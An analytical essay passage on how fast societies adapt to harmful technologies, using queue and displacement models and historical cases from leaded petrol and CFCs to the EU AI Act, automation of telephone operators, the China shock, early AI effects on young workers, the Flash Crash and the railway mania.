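### The adaptation gap as a queue

The adaptation gap is the set of widely used technologies whose harms society has not yet responded to effectively. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, a profile of the sociologist, continual technological change can be expected to create new lags while people eliminate old ones. The size of the gap therefore depends on how fast technologies enter it and how long they stay.

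Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects these quantities:

adaptation gap = arrival rate × response time

If ten customers enter a shop each hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop holds five customers on average. The law applies to long-run averages in any stable system, even if customers arrive irregularly and some stay much longer than others.

| Harmful technologies a year (illustration) | Response time | Average adaptation gap |
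|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 |
| 5 | 20 years | 100 |
| 5 | 4 years | 20 |

If arrivals rise fivefold, society must respond five times as fast to keep the gap from growing. The gap grows gradually, which can hide the problem. If arrivals jumped from one a year to five, a gap of 20 would reach 40 after five years and 100 only after twenty. With narrow tools, a 1.5- to 3-fold acceleration seems plausible. If harmful technologies arrive in proportion to technology as a whole, that would increase a gap of 20 to between 30 and 60.

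This calculation assumes that response time stays the same when more technologies arrive. But legislatures and agencies have limited staff and attention. If five technologies arrive each year and they can deal with only two, the backlog grows by three a year. Each new technology then waits longer than the one before, so the calculation understates the problem.

The model also counts every technology equally, but one very harmful product can do more harm than dozens of minor ones. A government that deals with the worst technologies first could have a large gap but little harm, though it would need to know early which ones are worst.

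### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped develop two products whose harms took decades to bring under control. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in 1923. The next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, and the Surgeon General, the head of the US public health service, called a conference. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted at the conference that exhaust lead would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

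A government committee examined 252 men and found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. It recommended more research, but the government left most of it to the industry. Sales resumed in 1926, and by the mid-1930s most American petrol contained lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

In 1973 the EPA ordered a gradual reduction in the lead added to petrol. It also required petrol stations to offer unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install to reduce other pollution. Manufacturers sued, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in 1976. Some of the best evidence came only after lead use had begun to fall. *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels Between 1976 and 1980* (Annest, Pirkle and colleagues, 1983) found that Americans' average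 blood lead had dropped by 37 percent in four years, in step with the decline in lead used in petrol. In 1985 the agency cut the permitted amount by about 90 percent.

Midgley and his colleagues also developed a family of refrigerants, the chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs, from 1928. They seemed safer than older refrigerants, which could catch fire or poison people. After the Second World War, manufacturers also put them in millions of spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, break up and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, two years later.

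| Step | Leaded petrol in the United States | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | About 1930 | About 1950 |
| First serious warning of public harm | 1925 | 1974 |
| First important limit | 1973 | 1978, in American spray cans |
| Strong measured evidence | 1983 | 1985 |
| Strict general limit | 1986 | 1989, when the treaty took effect |
| End of ordinary use or production | 1996 | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere |
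| Response time to the strict limit | About 56 years | About 39 years |

The dates of wide use are approximate, and choosing a different endpoint would change the totals by a decade or more. The timing also differed in other countries. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021.

Regulation of CFCs and leaded petrol was delayed at different stages. With CFCs, about 24 years passed before anyone had a good reason to worry, and governments then agreed on a treaty within 13 years. Agreement was easier because there were few producers, and some of them expected to sell substitutes. People warned about leaded petrol before it was widely used, but almost half a century passed before the first important limit. Better tools for chemistry and atmospheric modelling might have cut many years from the CFC response. They would probably have helped less with leaded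 petrol, because the companies that sold it also paid for most of the research into its safety.

Both cases are famous partly because the harm was large and lasted so long. They show that a response can take several decades, but two such cases cannot establish an average, and the 20 years in the queue calculation is only an illustration.

### Unequal acceleration

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares speeding up technology alone to slowing down everyone and everything that doesn't speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make the same decisions about new inventions with a tenth of the time to learn about and discuss them. This wouldn't be a problem if everything, including human thought, happened ten times as fast, because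 the same events would then follow in the same order.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, to match its estimate of a century of progress in a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to persuade his captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

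His remark is good evidence that time for discussion mattered in 1962, but the compressed crisis shows less exactly what faster research would do. Faster research would shorten a crisis only if the new weapons or communications required faster decisions. It would not make Soviet cargo ships cross the Atlantic in a tenth of the time. It would more directly shorten the peaceful years between inventions, when governments learn from one danger before the next arrives. Between 1945 and 1970 the nuclear powers developed hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles and missile submarines. They also created a crisis hotline and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. If technology had advanced three times as fast, the same weapons would have arrived in a little over eight years, while diplomats would still have needed about as long to negotiate.

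Some responses speed up with technology. Computers can search medical records for side effects, and better sensors can detect pollution sooner. Fixed terms of office, court procedures and the years it takes to train an expert are harder to shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help people make decisions, but think human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how fast people can make good decisions.

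### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act shows how long a large, well-resourced government can take to pass a law even when it deliberately sets out to regulate. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and member states were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added rules for these models before reaching agreement in December 2023.

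The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk AI were not due to begin until August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The Commission had argued for more time largely because the technical standards that firms would use to comply were not ready. Unless lawmakers postpone them again, the main high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

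Other parts of the EU AI Act took effect sooner. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. That was faster than the regulation of leaded petrol, although legal duties are only part of an effective response.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a general mismatch in speed between AI development, where the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, and major legislation, which usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. One of its examples is the use of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, to decide which models need stricter rules. The AI Act does this with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Developers have since found that they can also improve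 results by letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers, which a threshold based on training does not capture.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma", similar to Collingridge's. A government may entrench a rule that doesn't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits for proof. They add that AI companies often know things about their products that outsiders don't, including internal test results. This information can therefore take some time to reach regulators, as it might in any industry that tests its own products. Governments can shorten this delay by requiring companies to report tests and incidents, without waiting for science to advance.

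### A fast response

Regulators can act quickly, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. On 2 December, Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech after a trial with more than 43,000 participants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it nine days later, three weeks after the companies had applied. Clinical development, which usually takes ten years, had taken less than one.

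Much of the preparation was already in place. Researchers had studied related viruses and this type of vaccine for years, and Congress had given the FDA its modern emergency powers in 2004. Governments agreed to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so companies could build production lines during the trials. Companies overlapped trial stages that they would normally have run one after another. Because of the epidemic, enough participants caught the virus within months to show that the vaccine protected people.

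Authorising a vaccine differs from controlling a harmful product because the manufacturer wants the vaccine authorised as much as the public does. A better test of control came in April 2021, when American agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine less than two months after its rollout began. Doctors had reported six cases of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. Doctors knew where to report unusual illnesses, officials knew how many doses people had received, and the agencies already had authority to act.

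A response can take only weeks if people are already looking for the harm and someone has the power to stop it. Response times therefore aren't fixed, but governments may not be able to respond to everything this quickly. In 2020 they concentrated money, expertise and political attention on one disease, COVID-19. If several technologies needed the same effort at once, each would get less, and a harm that built up as slowly as lead poisoning might never be treated as an emergency.

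### Does existing law already cover new technology?

General liability law is a serious objection to the pacing problem, because someone hurt by a new product can sue without waiting for a legislature to act. Judges can apply old principles, such as the duty to take reasonable care, to machines that nobody had imagined when those principles developed. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to look for harms before regulators do.

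Ogburn's case of industrial accidents is a useful historical test because American courts had a general law of negligence throughout the period. The law worked poorly. In New York in the early 1900s, insurance companies paid in only about one of every eight injury cases reported to them, even after the state had reformed its liability law. In Illinois, only 53 percent of the injured workers who received compensation were paid within two years. Judges had adapted the old principles to factories in ways that protected employers, and legislatures had to replace much of the system.

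Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect liability law to provide basic protection against harms from AI, while others doubt that it suits AI well. A victim may find it hard to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and the model's developer, the company that built a product from it, and the user can share responsibility. Narrow tools should cause fewer such problems, since each has a clearer purpose and a court can more easily judge whether it worked as intended.

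Structural harms are harder for liability law to address, even if every tool works properly. A person with skin cancer could not show which spray cans had thinned the ozone layer, and no single manufacturer had caused the damage. Liability is therefore most useful for injuries with an identifiable victim and a traceable cause. It reduces the number of technologies that need special legislation, but some, such as CFCs and leaded petrol, still need it.

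### Ways to respond faster

Governments can write rules that are easier to change. Marchant suggests quicker rule-making, specialised courts, regular reviews, and sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. He also suggests rules that state a required outcome and let companies choose how to achieve it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends that international bodies regularly review AI safety standards and that developers share information about incidents.

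These methods have drawbacks, several of which Marchant and colleagues acknowledge. Legislators often renew expiring laws without rethinking them. Broad principles leave companies unsure what they must do and can turn into detailed rules over time. The United States has a fast procedure that lets an agency adopt a rule without the usual consultation, but a single objection forces the agency to withdraw the rule. The procedure works for uncontroversial corrections but is nearly useless against a harmful product, because anyone who profits from the product can object.

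The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging example. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through a decision that binds all of them, without every national parliament ratifying a new agreement. The treaty also provides for regular scientific assessments. In 1987 members agreed only to halve the use of the main CFCs, but by 1992 they had decided to end production in rich countries by 1996. The imperfect early limits did little harm because members had agreed in advance on how to improve them.

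As AI gets cheaper and more people can build it, controlling who has a capability becomes harder. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes going beyond rules for developers, with measures that reduce the damage from a capability after it has spread. These measures avoid harmful uses, defend people against them, or remedy their effects. One of the paper's cases is election manipulation. For forged recordings of a candidate, avoidance could mean criminal penalties, defence could mean a reliable way to verify genuine recordings, and remedy could mean procedures for correcting the record before people vote.

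Many such measures work against several technologies. Disease monitoring can detect natural and engineered outbreaks, and good backups help a hospital after a cyberattack or a flood. In the queue model, such general preparations let a society deal with some new technologies almost as soon as they arrive. They don't suit every harm, though. People could not have adapted very well to leaded petrol while still burning it, so the effective response was to remove the lead.

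Regulators can also use AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI, and narrow tools could already read studies, compare company reports and flag unusual patterns of illness. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an AI assistant that helps its staff read and summarise documents. CNN reported the following month that employees had caught it citing studies that did not exist. Elsa is built on a general language model. A narrow tool that only retrieves existing studies might avoid that error, but staff would still need time to check important results.

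The bottleneck formula applies to rulemaking too. Suppose a rule takes five years to make, including two for reading evidence and drafting. A tool that did this work instantly would still leave three years of consultation, negotiation and lawsuits, so the rule would arrive only about 1.7 times as fast. Opponents of a rule can also use automation, and fairly simple software is enough. When American regulators consulted the public on internet rules in 2017, they received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake and had been sent with such software.

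Tools are therefore likely to speed up finding harms more than agreeing on what to do about them. They would help most with products like CFCs, whose danger nobody had noticed. With leaded petrol, a regulator in 1925 would have gained more from independent research funding and a legal duty to repeat the study ten years later.

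## Jobs, firms and financial markets under fast change

Labour markets can adjust to a new technology without new legislation. When a machine replaces one kind of worker, some of those workers find other jobs, employers think of new uses for the rest, and young people train for something else. This has worked fairly well over the long run, since rich countries still employ most of their adults after two centuries of mechanisation. But these adjustments take time, so the number of people out of work at any moment depends on how fast jobs disappear as well as how many disappear in the end.

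### A model of displacement

Suppose that technology displaces workers at a yearly rate d, and that displaced workers find new jobs at a yearly rate f. If u is the share of the workforce that is out of work, then d(1 − u) lose their jobs each year and fu find new ones. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, which gives

share out of work = d / (d + f)

A re-employment rate of 1 means finding a new job takes a year on average, and a rate of 0.5 means it takes two years.

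| Displaced each year (illustration) | Average time to find work | Share out of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 year | About 2% |
| 10% | 1 year | About 9% |
| 10% | 2 years | About 17% |

Suppose a technology will eventually displace 40 percent of a workforce, either over twenty years at 2 percent a year or over four years at 10 percent. If every displaced worker needs a year to find a new job, the total loss is the same in both cases: four years of work for every ten workers. Faster displacement concentrates this loss in a shorter period, but it increases the total only if it also makes the search longer, for example because many people with the same skills apply for the same vacancies. If the search takes two years, the loss rises to eight years of work for every ten workers.

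When a factory closes, its former employees spend less in local shops, which then hire fewer people. If many workers lose their jobs in a short period, unemployment insurance can also come under strain. A fund that can support 2 percent of workers for twenty years may run out of money when it has to support 9 percent at once.

The 1.5- to 3-fold acceleration that seems plausible with narrow tools would have a moderate effect in this model. If displacement rose in proportion, from 2 percent a year to between 3 and 6 percent, the share out of work would also be between 3 and 6 percent. It would reach about 11 percent at the upper end if finding work took two years. These figures are averages, and the formula relies on three simplifications that historical studies give reason to doubt. It treats everyone alike, counts people as recovered even if their new job pays much less, and assumes that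 all of them eventually return to work.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared this description with modern estimates of British output and wages. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 percent, but the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

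Allen explains the pause with a growth model in which people save out of profits and rents. New technology increased the demand for capital, so the rate of profit roughly doubled and profits' share of national income rose from about a fifth to over two fifths. Factory owners reinvested much of this money. Wages began to keep up with productivity only around the middle of the century, once there was enough capital for the new technology. Allen finds that his model fits the trends without the bad harvests, Napoleonic Wars and grain tariffs that other historians blame.

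Gregory Clark, an economic historian, thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than these estimates imply, which would make workers the winners. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Measured against the prices of the goods workers made, wages grew about as fast as productivity. Their buying power lagged mainly because the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving technology seriously reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere". Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840.

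Allen and Crafts agree that typical workers gained much less than the growth in output would suggest, and this lasted longer than most of them lived. But the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. Allen estimates that better technology added only about 0.7 percent a year to productivity between 1800 and 1830. So although the pause is good evidence that wages can lag for decades, it is poor evidence about what happens when technology speeds up. If Allen's explanation is right, faster change would hurt workers for longer only if investment didn't speed up too.

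### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, or separating grain from its husks, provided up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income before mechanisation. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From 1830 to 1832, labourers in 45 counties burned barns, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents. People called these the Captain Swing riots, after the name that rioters signed on threatening letters.

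Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how far threshing machines caused the riots. They located the machines using agricultural surveys and regional newspapers, which carried farm sale notices and manufacturers' advertisements, and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with machines and 13.6 percent in those without.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers tended not to grow wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots, yet before 1830 they had been no more prone to unrest. This method gives an estimate of more than six additional riots per extra machine, compared with about 0.4 in the simple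 comparison. The larger figure is hard to take literally, because advertisements revealed machines in only about a tenth of the parishes where rioters attacked them, so each machine in the data probably represents several real ones.

The effect of machines was about three times as large in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, where a labourer could more easily find other work. Caprettini and Voth consider this result only suggestive, because their soil method is too weak for samples half the size. But the displacement model would predict the same pattern, because a nearby town raises the re-employment rate.

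Winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where threshing machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. These figures alone would hardly have shown the danger, because many people who still had work had lost much of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented his threshing machine in 1786 and farmers adopted the machines in larger numbers after 1810, so the change was fast only relative to a labourer's ability to respond to it in a remote village. A poor harvest, news of revolution in France and the earlier loss of common land also contributed to the unrest.

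### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. Over the next twenty years, AT&T introduced dial telephones in more than half of the national network. When a city switched over, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost at once.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that adopted mechanical telephone switching at different times with cities that had not adopted it by 1940. It uses family trees to follow individual women across complete census records, because many changed their names when they married. Telephone operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later than operators elsewhere. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely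 to be working at all. Among those who still worked, the switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

Girls who grew up in the same cities did much better. The share of young women in work did not fall, because they became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead. Feigenbaum and Gross found no good evidence that their wages fell either. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. This happened less in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

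Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a government survey from the time, in which 51 of 78 displaced operators had jobs a year later. This roughly matches a re-employment rate of 1 per year in the displacement model, which implies that about 63 percent, or 49 of the 78, find work within a year. The sample is tiny, and some of the women may not have been looking for work.

AT&T's replacement of telephone operators was sudden in each city but slow across the country. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross) explains that AT&T had built so much of its business around operators that it took nearly a century to replace them all. Displaced operators could therefore move to a town that still needed them, and older operators did become somewhat more likely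 to move away. If a software company releases a tool everywhere on the same day, workers may have no such town to go to, though employers would still adopt the tool at different speeds.

### Places recovered, workers didn't

Chinese exports to the United States grew very quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. For American factory workers, the effect was much like that of a new machine that made the same goods for less. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that wages and employment in exposed areas stayed low for at least ten years, although economists had expected workers to move to other industries or regions. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the damage to employment rates and incomes was still there in 2019, even though the growth in import competition had levelled off by 2010.

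*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later study, follows individual workers as well as areas. It measures how much competition from Chinese imports each local labour market faced, given the goods it had specialised in. It uses Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand. It then compares typical areas with those whose exposure was one standard deviation above the average.

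| Change since 2000 in a more exposed area, in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, as a share of the initial working-age population | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, on the same basis | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Share of working-age adults in work | −1.4 | About −1 |

By 2019 the exposed areas had gained more jobs than they had lost, but because their population had also grown, a smaller share of adults was working. Immigrants and young people starting their first jobs filled most of the new positions, which were often low-paid jobs in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. Former factory workers mostly stayed in these areas, and on average they never made up their lost earnings.

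The numbers compare exposed areas with others, so they don't measure whether the country as a whole gained or lost jobs. Imports also made goods cheaper for everyone, but even with generous estimates of that benefit, Autor and colleagues calculate that average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of local areas. Countries that sold more to China in return, such as Germany, lost fewer jobs.

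Autor's results and those on telephone operators suggest that the re-employment rate in the model combines two different rates, one for places and one for individual workers. A place can replace its lost jobs in ten or twenty years, but mostly new people fill them. For an older worker with specialised skills, the rate may be close to zero. When technology changes slowly, many jobs disappear as their holders retire and young people avoid the occupation, so few workers have to look for new work. The most important reason speed matters is probably that when an occupation disappears in five years instead of thirty, most of the people in it are still in the middle of their careers.

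### Amodei's argument about time

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people may have less time to adapt to AI than they had in earlier transitions. Farm machinery displaced most farm workers, but their children and grandchildren could work in factories and later in offices. Amodei sees reason to expect something worse from AI, mainly because it is improving within years rather than generations and because it covers a very wide range of mental work. People who lose one office job may find that AI is taking over the similar jobs they would have moved to. He expects AI to disrupt about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

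He bases his forecasts on systems far more capable than narrow tools, ones that would outperform Nobel laureates in most fields and carry out long tasks on their own. Without such systems, the second reason is much weaker, because a narrow tool can't do the other jobs that displaced workers might take. Telephone operators, for example, could become typists because the dial telephone didn't automate typing.

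Amodei's argument still has some force in this scenario. Companies could introduce separate tools for translation, bookkeeping, illustration and customer service within a few years of one another, and each would remove jobs that people displaced by the others might have taken. The displacement rate would rise while the re-employment rate fell. Amodei also has an interest in describing the technology as powerful, since his company sells it, although forecasting mass unemployment is an unusual way to promote a product. His argument explains what made earlier transitions bearable better than it forecasts what would happen in this scenario.

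### Young workers since 2022

The first signs of displacement by AI may be among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 16 percent by autumn 2025 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them.

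Evidence from early 2026 points to less hiring rather than more layoffs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported in January that the fall in employment among young workers came mostly from fewer people entering exposed jobs. In March, Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but they did find that young people had become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was only just statistically significant. In the model, this would mean that the re-employment rate was falling for newcomers while the displacement rate stayed about the same.

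American interest rates rose steeply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in tax law made software developers more expensive to employ. All three hit young programmers hard, and job advertisements for programmers were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm to remove the effect of anything that hit a whole company, and the gap remained when they left out technology firms. This removes much of the influence of those other causes, but a company short of money may still cut junior programmers before junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI.

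Other data show little effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had barely changed earnings or working hours. Denmark might differ from the United States, and an average across all workers can hide a problem among beginners. Most likely, AI accounts for part of the gap in young people's hiring and has had little effect on total employment. The evidence concerns general-purpose models, and narrow tools might have had less effect.

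A fall in junior hiring would cause a structural problem even if nobody lost a job. Experienced programmers and lawyers learned their work by doing junior tasks that tools can now do. A firm that hires no beginners saves money at once and can recruit experienced people from its competitors later. If every firm does this, there will eventually be nobody experienced to recruit. A single firm could do little about the shortage, because it would pay to train beginners and might then lose them to competitors.

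### The Flash Crash

Financial markets can react to a new technology in seconds, which creates its own problems. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell several percent within minutes and mostly recovered, all in about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. Some shares in large companies traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

The two American market regulators reconstructed these events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). An investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid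 holding contracts for long, so their programs soon sold them again, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

This trading increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Prices fell further, and other firms' programs, designed to stop when prices moved unusually, withdrew from the market. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices began to rise.

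Every program involved in the crash was a narrow tool that followed simple instructions. Their owners could have switched them off, and most worked as designed. The crash came from the way the programs interacted, which nobody had tested because no single firm could test everyone else's programs. Human direction was of limited use because the worst was over before most people understood what was happening.

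The futures exchange disputed the regulators' account, arguing that the large seller had behaved normally and made up only a small part of the trading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with trying to move prices that day by placing huge orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Misuse may have contributed to the crash, but one man's orders could have had such an effect only in a market that was already fragile.

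The lasting harm was small, partly because exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares within weeks. The pauses also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 they stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the paused shares. Still, finance is an encouraging case because someone can stop the whole market and cancel a mistaken trade. Companies that use interacting programs to run power grids or deliver medicine could not reverse the effects of a mistake in this way.

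### The railway mania

Investment can also go wrong over years, when people must commit money before they can know what a technology is worth. Suppose a factory costs £100 million and earns £15 million a year, so it would pay for itself in just under seven years. If a better process makes it worthless after four, its owners lose £40 million. Faster change makes it riskier to build anything durable, but it also makes waiting riskier, because a competitor may take the market first.

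Britain's first main railway lines paid investors good dividends, and railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845. Promoters proposed hundreds of new lines, and in 1846 alone Parliament passed more than 260 railway acts. A small government board began examining the merits of each scheme in 1844, but Parliament often ignored its advice, and the government abolished its powers within a year.

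Buyers of new railway shares paid a small deposit, and companies demanded the rest over several years as they built the line. A family could therefore commit to paying far more than it had. The cost of the boom became clear only when these demands arrived. In 1847 railway building took up around 7 percent of national income. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value, and companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved.

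Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the railway mania, argues that investors could have foreseen the trouble, because simple arithmetic on how much people travelled would have shown that the planned lines could not all be profitable. The economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner judge the investors less harshly, many of whom were experienced businessmen. They may both be right. Each line's promoters could reasonably estimate its traffic by assuming that few competing lines would open, but nobody knew how many would, and investors committed themselves to the next lines before they saw results from the new ones.

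Speed was a large part of the problem in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. If promoters had proposed the same lines over thirty years, later investors would have learned from the early results. Still, Britain ended the decade with about 6,000 miles of railway, nearly three times as much as in 1844, and the trains kept running even when the shares changed hands. A boom like this can ruin many families and still leave something useful behind. The danger to society is greater when banks lend the money, as they did for American houses before 2008, because their losses also hurt people who never invested.

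### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if they take a new job at lower pay. People receive it only once they are working, which gives them a reason to accept an imperfect job quickly. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, offered wage insurance to people aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference for up to two years, with a limit on the total. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age cutoff. Those who qualified were between 8 and 17 percentage points more likely to be in work over the next two years, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the cost of the insurance.

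A randomised trial in Canada in the 1990s had weaker results. It offered displaced workers 75 percent of their loss in earnings, and raised the share in full-time work after six months by about 4 percentage points. Neither study can show what happens if everyone has wage insurance. Some of the people who found work sooner may have taken jobs that others would have got, and this matters more when many displaced workers compete for few vacancies.

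Retraining has a more mixed record. Trade Adjustment Assistance also paid for courses and supported people while they studied. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so approval was partly a matter of luck. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used this variation and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. In an American trial at ordinary job centres, adding money for training to advice did not measurably raise earnings within 30 months. Programmes that train people for particular local employers do better. They raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent in randomised trials, though they chose their applicants carefully and mostly served low-paid workers who had not lost a long career.

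Employers' own promises are less reliable. AT&T talked about retraining its operators. But very few of them had other telephone jobs ten years later, Feigenbaum writes in *Adjusting to Automation*, a post on the history and politics blog Broadstreet.

Rapid change weakens retraining more than wage insurance. Retraining requires predicting which skills will be needed, and a two-year course can prepare people for a job that the next tool replaces. Wage insurance requires no such forecast, but its cost rises with displacement. Suppose every displaced worker takes a 20 percent pay cut and the government covers half of it for two years. If 2 percent of workers are displaced each year, this costs about 0.4 percent of all wages. If 10 percent are, it costs about 2 percent, which is expensive but affordable for a rich country. Wage insurance would not help people who find no new job or young people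 who never got a first one. Governments would also need to have it in place before the layoffs came, and the US Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost their jobs because of trade, lapse in 2022.

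## Social norms and public knowledge

Social norms also limit the harms of technology. These are informal rules that people follow partly because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. For example, most people don't read their friends' letters, and a newspaper that prints an invented interview loses its readers' trust. Norms matter most for communication technologies, because governments that protect free speech leave people to decide what to believe and repeat.

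### How norms form

One hypothesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry describes, is that norms such as honesty and promise-keeping emerge in small groups whose members keep dealing with one another. Theorists model this with repeated games. A trader who cheats gains once but loses later business if people find out, so

expected loss from cheating = chance of discovery × number of later dealings × loss per dealing

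Suppose that cheating earns £10 and a bad reputation costs £2 in each later dealing. A village trader who expects 50 more dealings, with a 90 percent chance of discovery, stands to lose £90 by cheating and so has good reason to be honest. Someone using an anonymous online account who expects five more dealings, with a 10 percent chance of discovery, stands to lose only £1.

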